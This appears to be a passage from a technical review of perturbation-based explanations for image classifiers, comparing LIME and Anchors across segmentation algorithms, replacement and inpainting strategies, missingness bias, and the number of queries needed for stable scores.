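Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of the four algorithms within LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 network to detect malaria in pictures of single blood cells, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They picked 100 images of infected cells, each with one visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they used the Jaccard index to compare LIME's highest-scoring segment with the marked region.

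| Algorithm | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The table shows that LIME's default quickshift settings were a poor fit for small cell images, but quickshift itself may not have been. Schallner and colleagues left only the first quickshift row at the default settings and tuned every other row to maximise the index that the table reports. Tuning alone raised quickshift's score by 0.37, four times the gap that remained between tuned quickshift and compact watershed. The table therefore doesn't fully support their broader conclusion that other methods suit LIME better than quickshift.

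A Jaccard index of 0.98 is also surprisingly high, because it would mean that a hand-marked patch and a superpixel coincide almost pixel for pixel. One possible explanation is that the calculation also counted background pixels outside both. That would favour algorithms with small segments, and Schallner and colleagues describe compact watershed's segments as very small and even. They expected compact watershed to do worse where the relevant features are large and irregular. They also began a second case study on stressed tobacco plants but dropped it because the classifier was right on only half of the test images.

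Agreement with the region a person marked is an ambiguous goal. It shows that the top segment fits the parasite, which is reassuring if the network uses the parasite to classify the image. If the network relied on something else, a faithful explanation would have to disagree with the marked region.

A user can draw the segments by hand instead of tuning an algorithm until it matches a person's outline. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built a tool for this in *LIMEcraft*. They object that automatic segments ignore what the picture shows. Two objects can share a segment when one partly covers the other, when their colours are similar, or when an organ's edge on an X-ray is faint. A zebra's stripes split it into many segments, and noise changes the outlines unpredictably.

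In LIMEcraft, the user outlines a region such as a skin lesion or uploads a ready-made outline. K-means then divides the inside and the outside separately, into as many segments as the user chooses, so no segment crosses the outline. In one of the paper's photographs, ordinary LIME split a lesion into only two segments, too few to show which part of it mattered.

Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to ten handwritten digits and measured how much the explanations changed. With strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, and with little or no noise the two were comparable. The result follows partly from LIMEcraft's design, since adding noise to the pixels doesn't move an outline drawn by hand.

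Twenty people also tried both tools on an Inception network and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. One of the largest differences was for the choice of boundaries. They disagreed on whether they would use LIMEcraft again. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, that people don't outline what they fail to notice. A network that relies on an overlooked mark in a corner would be harder to catch if the user had drawn every segment around the expected evidence.

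LIMEcraft also lets the user recolour, enlarge, move or rotate the outlined region. These edits can test properties that showing and hiding segments cannot, such as the tint of the sepia photograph. In one test, recolouring a lesion changed the network's prediction from mole (55%) to benign keratosis (99.8%).

### Document pages

Scanned documents are a hard test for segmentation because colour and texture are poor guides to how a page is organised. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared nine segmentations on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the network often confuses.

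Four of the nine segmentations were quickshift, SLIC, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and a 4×4 grid of equal rectangles over the page. The other five used the text boxes and filled the space between them with a grid, each with a different grid size. LIME hid each segment on a coin flip, replaced hidden segments with black, fitted a linear surrogate without a penalty, and made between 100 and 8,000 queries per explanation.

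Telnoff and colleagues measured consistency by running LIME several times on the same page with new random masks. For each pair of runs, they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. If n segments have no ties and δ is the difference between a segment's ranks in the two runs, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If one run ranks the beagle's segments head, body, grass and another ranks them head, grass, body, the ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Every segment counts equally in the correlation, so a page with many blank segments can have a low consistency even if the top three never change.

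Two measures, deletion and insertion, test whether the segments' scores match the classifier's behaviour. Deletion hides the segments one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the classifier's probability for the class being explained after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion starts with everything hidden and reveals the segments in the same order, so the area should be large.

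Hiding the beagle's head, then its body, then the grass takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under this curve is 0.27. Revealing them in the same order takes it from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, with an area of 0.57. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas. Both measures rely on the classifier's response to heavily altered pictures, which is a weakness.

| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
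|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, background as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes with 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes with 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
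| Text boxes with 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes with 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Consistency rose with the number of queries for every segmentation. Divisions with few segments became highly consistent early, while finely divided pages needed far more queries. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments aligned with the structure of a document make LIME more stable and more faithful, and that segmentation is part of the explanation method rather than neutral preparation.

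### Text boxes, or just fewer segments?

The second conclusion is sound, but the table gives less support to the first. The most consistent segmentation is the plain 4×4 grid, which ignores where the text is. Adding text boxes to it made all four measures worse, with consistency dropping from 0.975 to 0.843. The three finest combinations were less consistent than SLIC, although they contained the same text boxes as the best combinations.

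The number of segments explains this pattern better. Telnoff and colleagues plotted consistency against the number of segments, page by page, and found that consistency fell as the number grew.

A rough calculation shows how much the number can do on its own. Suppose LIME draws N coin-flip masks over d segments, weights them equally, and finds scores scattered around zero. Let R² be the share of the variation that a weighted sum could explain with unlimited masks. If the rest behaves like random noise, the correlation between the scores of two runs is about

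1 / (1 + (1 − R²)/R² × d/(N − d))

With N = 1,000 and R² = 0.5, this gives 0.98 for 16 segments, 0.90 for 100 and 0.70 for 300. The last two grids in the table have 200 and 300 cells before any text boxes are added. Telnoff and colleagues do not state how many queries they used for the table, so the comparison is only approximate, but differences as large as those they report could arise even if every segmentation suited the page equally well. A direct test would compare the text boxes with the same number of boxes placed at random.

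Telnoff and colleagues do not say whether they computed the R² column on the masks used for fitting or on new ones. R² is inflated when computed on the fitting masks, and more so with more segments. Even if the outputs were unrelated to the masks, a fit to 1,000 masks would have an R² of about 0.30 with 300 segments and 0.02 with 16. With 8,000 masks, the R² for 300 segments would drop to 0.04.

From the 10×10 to the 30×10 grid, R² rises from 0.244 to 0.285 while consistency falls from 0.763 to 0.615. Quickshift likewise has a higher R² than SLIC but a much lower consistency. Both patterns are expected when R² is computed on the same masks used for fitting, though finer segments can also describe a classifier better. Computing R² on new masks would distinguish between these explanations. Reusing the fitting masks can't explain the plain grid's high R², because it inflates R² most for finely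 divided pages.

The text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores. The number of segments doesn't fully explain this, because the 16-cell grid does worse on both. But much of the apparent advantage may come from never blacking out the page around the text. With text boxes only, the area between the boxes belongs to no segment and presumably stays visible throughout. When that area becomes a segment of its own, insertion falls from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion worsens from 0.031 to 0.359.

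The best argument for the text boxes comes from a known flaw in the data. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier research cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks use these codes as a shortcut in 25% to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes gave the code the highest score. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it was 71st.

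This is useful evidence that one segmentation can reveal a shortcut that another hides, but the count covers only the 15 pages on which the text boxes had already found the code. Telnoff and colleagues do not report how often SLIC found it when the text boxes did not. They also did not test whether hiding only the code on the 15 pages changed the label, which would take one query per page.

They attribute SLIC's failure to coarse segments that merge the code with the blank paper around it and dilute its score. But LIME doesn't average a segment's score over its area, so hiding a segment that contains the whole code removes the whole code, however much paper goes with it. The failure seems more likely to come from a code being split across several segments, which would share its score, or from sampling noise on a page with at least 71 segments.

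Each cell of a plain 4×4 grid covers a sixteenth of the page, which is too large to isolate the code. The most consistent segmentation in the table is therefore also one of the least specific. In the extreme case, treating the whole page as one segment would give a perfectly stable ranking but no information about which part of the page mattered.

### With the number of segments held equal

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 centres, so the two had about the same number of segments. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). They also varied how the masks were drawn and which formula turned the outputs into scores, including the formulas used by LIME and KernelSHAP.

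Their measure combines insertion and deletion. They cover a photograph in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and subtract the average probability in the second run from the average in the first. A larger difference means a better ranking of the pixels.

For LIME, the average was 17.4 percentage points with SLIC and 15.0 with the grid. Replacing LIME's formula with KernelSHAP's or two others kept the SLIC average between 17.1 and 18.0. So for ordinary photographs, segments that follow edges help when the number of segments is held constant, and the outlines mattered more than the choice between these formulas.

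In all these tests, Pihlgren and Främling used soft masks, so a hidden segment faded into the replacement colour towards its centre instead of ending at a sharp edge. Using the same masks to blend the scores of neighbouring segments near their borders raised LIME with SLIC slightly, from 17.4 to 18.2. The number of queries mattered far more than any of these choices. Averaged over the segmentations, LIME with random masks reached 6.8 with 50 queries and 24.1 with 400.

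*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses segments that follow whole objects. It takes them from Segment Anything (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects in photographs. SAM's outlines overlap because it may outline a car and also the car's door and window. DSEG-LIME discards outlines enclosing fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with each part below the object that contains it. It then gives LIME only the top level and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment.

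The test used 100 pictures, the network EfficientNetB4 and 256 queries per explanation. The four older algorithms were tuned to produce about as many segments as SAM, which averaged 21 per picture. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high scores.

| | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion check passed, of 100 pictures | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
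| Label kept when only the explanation is shown, of 100 | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Step-by-step deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation of scores over 16 runs | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Mean rating by people, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

The deletion check hides the explanation and tests whether the prediction changes. The fourth row is relevant to Telnoff and colleagues' claim about stability. With the number of segments matched, object-shaped segments were barely more stable than the rest, and quickshift was no worse than SLIC. On another network, ResNet-101, quickshift was more stable than SAM, with a standard deviation of 0.018 against 0.021. These are standard deviations for photographs, whereas Telnoff and colleagues used rank correlations for documents, but the result makes it more likely that the number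 of segments caused the differences in consistency.

SAM's clearest advantage is in the deletion check. This is partly because hiding a segment that holds the entire animal removes all the evidence at once, whereas hiding three SLIC segments may leave a leg or an ear. The explanations with SAM were also slightly larger. In the step-by-step test, plain LIME did worse with SAM's segments than with SLIC's. Three modified versions of LIME brought SAM's figure down to between 0.44 and 0.50 but hardly changed the others. Knab and colleagues don't explain this difference.

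The ratings come from 87 people who judged how intuitive they found explanations of 20 pictures. They clearly preferred outlines of whole objects, but that doesn't show that the network also works with whole objects. Knab and colleagues caution that intuitive explanations may not reflect the model's logic.

Whole objects can also be too coarse. The network labelled a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra" with a probability of 17%, and the first explanation highlighted the entire animal. DSEG-LIME can then split the highest-scoring segments into their parts and run LIME again, and the second explanation picked out areas with zebra-like patterns. Over all 100 pictures, this second round raised the average time from 28 to 48 seconds and reduced the number that passed the deletion check from 72 to 45, as expected with smaller segments.

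SAM's training covers some kinds of picture better than others. Given a photograph of a hermit crab that barely stood out from the sand, SAM returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the same photograph into segments because it doesn't need to recognise objects.

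## What should be put in place of a hidden segment?

A hidden segment has to be replaced with something, so every LIME score and every anchor depends on a comparison between the original segment and its replacement. Suppose LIME replaces a beagle's head with a brown patch and gives the head a score of 0.45. This means the probability of "beagle" is on average 0.45 higher with the head than with the patch. The score could be different if LIME used a black patch or painted-in grass instead.

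The invented beagle classifier shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. So far, hiding the beagle's head or body has only removed that part. The table below changes the effect of hiding but keeps the same classifier, three segments and equal weights for all masks.

| Effect of hiding | Scores of head; body; grass | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The segment disappears | 0.45; 0.35; 0 | head and body |
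| The body stays the same because its replacement looks just like it | 0.70; 0; 0 | head |
| A gap in the grass looks unnatural and halves the probability | 0.34; 0.26; 0.19 | whole picture |
| The dog reappears if either its head or its body is still visible | 0.40; 0.40; 0 | head or body alone |

Real replacements can cause all three of these problems.

### What each replacement removes

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
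|---|---|---|
| Segment's mean colour | texture and detail | leaves the overall colour and often the outline |
| One fixed colour | colour and texture | often leaves the outline, adds sharp edges |
| Blurred copy | fine detail | leaves large shapes and colours |
| Another picture | the segment's content | adds other objects and textures |
| Generated content | the segment's content, if it works | adds whatever the generator expects there |

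Of these options, mean colour, the default in both LIME's and Seldon's packages, changes the image least when segments are small. A photograph divided into hundreds of small segments can still look like a simplified version of itself when half of them are filled with their mean colours.

Blurring also leaves information that a classifier can use. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, completely blurred 2,000 photographs and still measured an average probability of 0.32 for the target class, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deliberately keeps the coarse content when explaining classifiers of very large images. It replaces each hidden pixel with the mean of its block in a 16×16 grid, so its results measure what the detail adds to that coarse content.

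For Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues lay another picture over the hidden segments. This removes the original content but adds new content that can also affect the classifier's prediction. An anchor for "beagle" then has to keep that label even when a different object fills the rest of the image. Seldon's documentation says users can supply the pictures to lay over, but a set of segments that keeps the label "beagle" against street scenes may lose it against pictures of other dogs.

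Even a plain colour can add evidence. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They hid one region at a time and compared five replacements:

- the lowest value in the image
- the mean value of one class, such as dry land
- a random value typical of the surroundings
- a patch from another image
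- the region's own pixels in shuffled order

Low radar values usually indicate water, so filling a segment of dry land with the lowest value makes it look flooded. The five replacements produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory explanations. When Schlegel and Hänsch tried random noise in a separate test, the network consistently classified the noisy regions as water. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) raises a similar objection to filling regions of a thermal image with zeros, because zero has no physical meaning there.

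### When hiding doesn't hide

Replacing a segment of uniform colour with its mean colour leaves the image unchanged. The classifier's mean output is therefore the same whether the mask shows or hides the segment, so with equal weights the segment's score is exactly zero. The earlier formula for linear classifiers gave zero when the differences from the replacement cancelled out, but this result holds for every classifier. A plain red sign could decide the label and still score zero. Anchors has the same problem, because adding the sign to a set of visible segments can't raise the set's precision. Using black as the replacement would fix this for the red sign, but a black sign would then have the same problem.

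A classifier can also recognize a hidden object from its outline. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the whole bird in 1,000 photographs, using four different methods, and counted how often an Inception network still predicted the right class.

| Bird replaced with | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| its own blurred copy | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| generated background | 8.9% |
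| random noise | 4.4% |

When a grey silhouette replaced the bird, the network still classified about one photograph in eight correctly. The background must account for some of these successes, since the network was still right on 8.9% of the photographs when generated background replaced the bird. Accuracy was lowest with noise, even though noise left the silhouette visible. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a replacement removed the bird, because the replacement may instead have confused the network.

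In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fixed replacements with LIME, looking for one that would avoid both problems: black, three mean colours (of the segment itself, the neighbouring segments and the whole image), and four median colours (taken from the image's border pixels, its border segments, the neighbouring segments and all segments). Some helped on particular images, but on a photograph that the network classified as "band-aid", none gave the segment with the band-aid the highest score.

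One can reasonably expect that segment to come first, and the network's gradient also suggested that it influenced the prediction. Still, this is one photograph, and Lindl and colleagues used it because LIME's default fails on it. All eight replacements can fail together, but this example doesn't show how often they do.

### Images the classifier was never trained on

A classifier learns from ordinary photographs, and its outputs are reliable, if at all, only for similar ones. A photograph with grey holes is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training images. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing segment or the picture's strange appearance.

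In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car was visible but segments of the background were greyed out. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the background matters more than the car.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches of 16×16 pixels and recorded the labels from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. As they blacked out more patches, the labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the labels had largely lost their connection to its content. The effect also appeared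 with superpixels and other fill colours, but was weaker with blurring and very large patches.

These results are worrying for LIME, which by default hides about half the segments in almost every perturbed image. If the classifier predicts "crossword puzzle" whichever segments are hidden, the probability of "beagle" stays near zero and LIME has almost no variation to fit. The problem would be smaller if each gap lowered the probability by the same amount, because all the scores would then rise together and keep their order.

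Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full. For ResNet-50, the top patches under two different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen patches would. Some of this disagreement could be sampling noise if each colour had its own random masks, because LIME had to score 196 patches from 1,000 queries. If runs differed only by this noise, the rough formula from the previous section would put the correlation between them at about 0.8 when a weighted sum explains half the variation in the outputs, and about 0.3 when it explains a tenth.

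The same problem can affect medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumour". When they masked irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". They measure the bias by comparing how often each label occurs before and after masking, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the Anchors search. If half of all scans are labelled "healthy" before masking and 80% after it, the divergence is 0.19. Some shift is expected because masking sometimes covers the tumour, but the bias persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely. They also warn that this weakness leaves explanation methods vulnerable to models built to mislead them.

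### Changing the classifier instead

One remedy is to use a classifier that can handle missing parts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden patches instead of replacing the patches, which removed most of the bias. Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box user doesn't have. But even with blacked-out pixels, their vision transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise finds vision transformers more robust to such images than convolutional networks.

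Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, which made it much less likely to change its label when patches were removed. But this is a different network, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. Their method, MCal, applies a linear formula to the raw scores that the network computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. They fit the formula so that masked images get the label of the unmasked original. For brain scans, this improved LIME's explanations by their measure, which tests whether the top-ranked parts alone preserve the network's confidence.

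However, LIME then explains the corrected classifier rather than the one in use. The fitting target is also still "tumour" when the mask covers the tumour itself, even though "healthy" might then be the right answer. The formula has m² + m coefficients for m labels, which is six for two labels but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000.

### LIME-G and generated content

Another remedy is to make the perturbed images look natural. In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen combined LIME with DeepFill, an inpainting model, which is a network that fills gaps in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Their method, LIME-G, used the same masks as plain LIME in their tests but filled the hidden segments with DeepFill's output instead of grey.

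They used each method to make 100,000 perturbed images from 200 photographs, and collected the labels. With grey segments, about 20.5% of the labels were from three of the 1,000 classes ("jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom). With DeepFill, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. They had picked the 200 photographs from those where the two methods differed most in stability, so the exact share may not hold for photographs in general.

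The explanations improved only slightly. LIME failed to locate the main object in 28.05% of ImageNet photographs, and LIME-G failed in 26.55%. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.136 for LIME and 0.117 for LIME-G.

### LILI

Lindl and colleagues updated this idea in July 2026 with LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability). It keeps LIME's segments, random masks and regression, but fills the hidden areas with LaMa, a newer inpainting model. LaMa's layers combine information from across the whole image, which helps it fill large gaps. Lindl and colleagues chose it over more realistic generators because an explanation usually needs about 1,000 filled images.

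LILI also enlarges the masks. Quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its segment, and LaMa can use the rim to paint the object back in. In one photograph, the hidden area covered most of three rose hips, and LaMa redrew all three from their remaining edges. With the mask extended by a few pixels, LaMa painted background instead. LILI computes each enlarged segment once and hides every pixel that lies in the enlarged version of any hidden segment.

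Larger masks also cover parts of the visible segments. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels with 60 segments, each segment averages about 1,500 pixels, roughly a square with sides of 40 pixels. If all of its neighbours are hidden, extending the mask by 3 pixels leaves 72% of the square visible, while extending it by 8 pixels leaves only 36%.

Lindl and colleagues compared three methods on ImageNet photographs, explaining the top label of an InceptionV3 network.

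| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | segment's mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score at the best mask size (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Stability, Kendall's W (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of images differs from a set of real ones. An Inception network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and FID compares the means and covariances of these numbers in the two sets. If each image had only one number, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs with five perturbed copies of each.

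LILI's images are clearly the closest to real photographs by FID. DeepFill's are further from real photographs than images filled with plain patches of mean colour, so generated content isn't always more realistic. A low FID also doesn't show that anything has been removed. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get an FID of zero, and an inpainting model that redraws the hidden object comes close to returning the original photograph.

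The saliency score tests the explanation itself. It takes the smallest rectangle around the high-scoring segments, enlarges that part of the photograph to full size and runs the classifier on it. If a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the resulting probability, the score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

A rectangle covering 20% of the image with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50. For each image, Lindl and colleagues tried 20 cut-offs for what counts as high-scoring and kept the best result, then averaged these results over 100 images. LILI beat LIME by 0.19, which is equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller at the same probability. The gain is modest, since the scores of the middle half of the images span more than 1. LILI did best with masks extended by 3 pixels, and with 8 pixels it fell behind LIME-G. Without extension it scored −1.766, so most of the gain over LIME came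 from the inpainting.

LILI's clearest success is the band-aid photograph, where it gave the band-aid the highest score. But plain LIME was the most stable of the three methods. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 100 images with new random masks. They compared the rankings of the ten segments with the largest average scores using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they don't agree at all. They suspect that LILI is less stable because its replacement for a segment changes with the rest of the mask, whereas LIME always uses the same colour. The enlarged masks also overlap, so hiding one segment affects its neighbours.

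In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, that LIME-G was more stable than LIME. For ten runs, the formula (10W − 1)/9 converts W to an average rank correlation.

| Average rank correlation between runs | LIME | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nguyen, 50 segments | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Lindl and colleagues, converted from W | 0.88 | 0.69 |

LIME-G's figures are almost the same in both tests, so the reversal comes from a change in plain LIME's figures. The tests used different networks, and the 2019 test ranked whole heatmaps while the 2026 test ranked ten segments. The 2019 version of LIME also filled segments with grey and made 500 queries, while the 2026 version used mean colours and made 1,000 by default. Inpainting may therefore improve stability compared with grey patches but not compared with mean colours.

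### When the generator paints the object back

An inpainting model fills a hidden segment based on what it learned from its training images, which for LaMa were photographs of places and of celebrities' faces. If it has learned that heads come with bodies, it may paint a body next to a visible head. The classifier needs both the head and the body, but in the last row of the beagle table, the head alone becomes an anchor with a precision of 1 because the generator supplies the missing body.

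This objection is particularly serious for Anchors, which keeps the important segments visible while hiding others. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a photograph and had DeepFill fill in the rest, it copied feathers and beaks into the background. An anchor search with such a generator could overestimate an anchor's precision, because the fill repeats evidence that only the anchor is supposed to provide.

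The masks can also be unfamiliar to the generator. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* describes filling in scattered pixels as out of distribution for Stable Diffusion, the large image generator it uses. LIME's random masks are coarser, but they also leave many separate gaps and cover about half the picture. This may be why DeepFill did so badly on FID.

Even with a more powerful generator, the user has to choose what to compare the image with. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical research that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This makes sense if a doctor wants to know whether the lesion caused the diagnosis. A general inpainting model might instead complete a partly hidden lesion, which would make the lesion's score too low. The user couldn't detect this from FID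 or the saliency score, but could see it by looking at a few perturbed images.

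## How many model queries does an explanation need before it stops changing?

Ten runs of LIME on one photograph, with the same segments and the same replacement, give ten slightly different sets of scores because each run draws new random masks. With more queries per run, the scores vary less between runs, but each run takes longer.

### What a run costs

LIME's running time is the number of queries times the time per query. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 queries, and around 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. In Lindl and colleagues' 2026 comparison, LIME took only 4.4 seconds to explain a prediction of InceptionV3, or about 4 milliseconds per query at the default of 1,000 queries.

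The 20 gradient computations that Garreau and Mardaoui used for integrated gradients take even less time. They are not 50 times faster than LIME's 1,000 queries, though, because computing a gradient means running the network backwards as well as forwards, which usually takes a few times longer than a query.

The number of queries Anchors needs is not fixed and depends first on how many sets of segments it compares. In a picture with 60 segments, a search that keeps ten candidates per round compares 60 sets in the first round, up to 545 in the second and up to 580 in the third. It may compare about 2,300 sets to reach an anchor of five segments. A search that keeps only one candidate per round compares 290.

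The number of queries also depends on how close the candidates' precisions are. For a search that keeps only one candidate but uses the paper's values for ε and δ, a rough calculation from the confidence bounds puts the first round at about 2,000 queries if one segment has a precision of 0.9 and the other 59 have 0.3. If all 60 have a precision of 0.5, the search has to narrow the upper bound of every segment except the current best to within about 0.09 of its observed precision. With an exploration level near 29, which the algorithm reaches late in such a search, that takes 29/(2 × 0.09²), or about 1,800 images for each of those 59 segments. The algorithm draws the same total number of images for the current best segment, so the round takes about 210,000 queries, or roughly 15 minutes at 4 milliseconds each. If the search keeps ten candidates, as the paper does, the first case also takes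 hundreds of thousands of queries, because the search then has to pick nine of the 59 equal segments as well. Reusing earlier queries would lower these figures somewhat.

Finally, Anchors has to confirm that the chosen set is precise enough. The table uses the exploration level of 9.3 from the earlier example with ten candidates and 60 segments.

| Share of images that keep the label | Images needed to put the lower bound above 0.95 |
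|---|---|
| 1.00 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 380 |
| 0.97 | 1,900 |
| 0.96 | 8,200 |

If a candidate's true precision is exactly 0.95, the test might never finish. Ribeiro and colleagues note that comparing two close candidates can also take a very large number of samples, and they suggest increasing the tolerance or δ, or capping their number. They report that each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but these include explanations for text and tables as well as images.

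Seldon's default settings are much faster, mainly because they are less strict. They keep one candidate and require a lower bound of only 0.90, so a set of superpixels that preserves the label in 97% of images passes after about 60 images instead of 1,900. The library sends images to the classifier in batches of 100, so one batch is enough.

### Why an explanation changes

Random masks are only one reason two explanations of the same prediction may differ. A user can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time.

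| Cause | How to isolate it | Do more queries help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | run LIME again with new masks and the same segments | yes |
| Segmentation settings | change the settings and keep the photograph | no |
| Small changes to the image | add slight noise and keep the old segment outlines | no |
| Several equally good anchors | run Anchors again with new masks | no |

Reusing the original image's segment outlines matters when testing the effect of adding a little noise. Otherwise, the noise may also move the outlines, and the two sets of scores would then belong to different segments.

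The last row can make Anchors look much less reliable than its precision estimates are. In the earlier example with 20 interchangeable segments, any four of them form an anchor, so there are 4,845 equally good anchors. If each run picks one at random, the anchors from two runs have an average Jaccard index of only 0.12. Both anchors are still correct, and more queries would not increase their agreement.

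Seldon's library lets the user set a seed, a starting number for the random generator, so that repeated runs return the same explanation. This is useful for an audit or a bug report, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate, since a different seed might have produced a different anchor.

### The sampling error of a LIME score

For LIME with equally weighted masks, the effect of the random masks is easy to derive. Suppose unlimited queries have already revealed the best weighted sum. For each perturbed image, let r be the residual, the part of the classifier's output that this sum gets wrong. In a real run with n queries, the error in the score of segment j is approximately the average of

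4(zⱼ − ½) × r

over the n images. The mask entry zⱼ is either 0 or 1, so the first factor is always −2 or +2, and each image contributes either −2r or +2r. If the residuals have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n such contributions has a standard deviation of

2σ/√n

With σ = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the sampling error is 0.4/31.6, or about 0.013. About 95% of runs give a score within 0.025 of its limit. Halving the error takes 4,000 queries, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100,000.

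The number of segments, d, has little direct effect. Fitting a score for each segment uses up some of the data, which roughly replaces n with n − d. With 60 segments, the error rises only from 0.0126 to 0.0130, but with 695, the number that quickshift found in the astronaut photograph, it rises to 0.023.

LIME's default weights also make little difference. When images are weighted unequally, n queries give only as much precision as (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights) equally weighted ones. For 60 segments and the default kernel width, 1,000 queries are equivalent to about 960, which raises the error by 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights its samples, but by this calculation the weights slightly increase the noise.

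The residual spread σ depends on the classifier, and a user can estimate it from a single run by multiplying the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs by √(1 − R²). If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and R² is 0.36, σ is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

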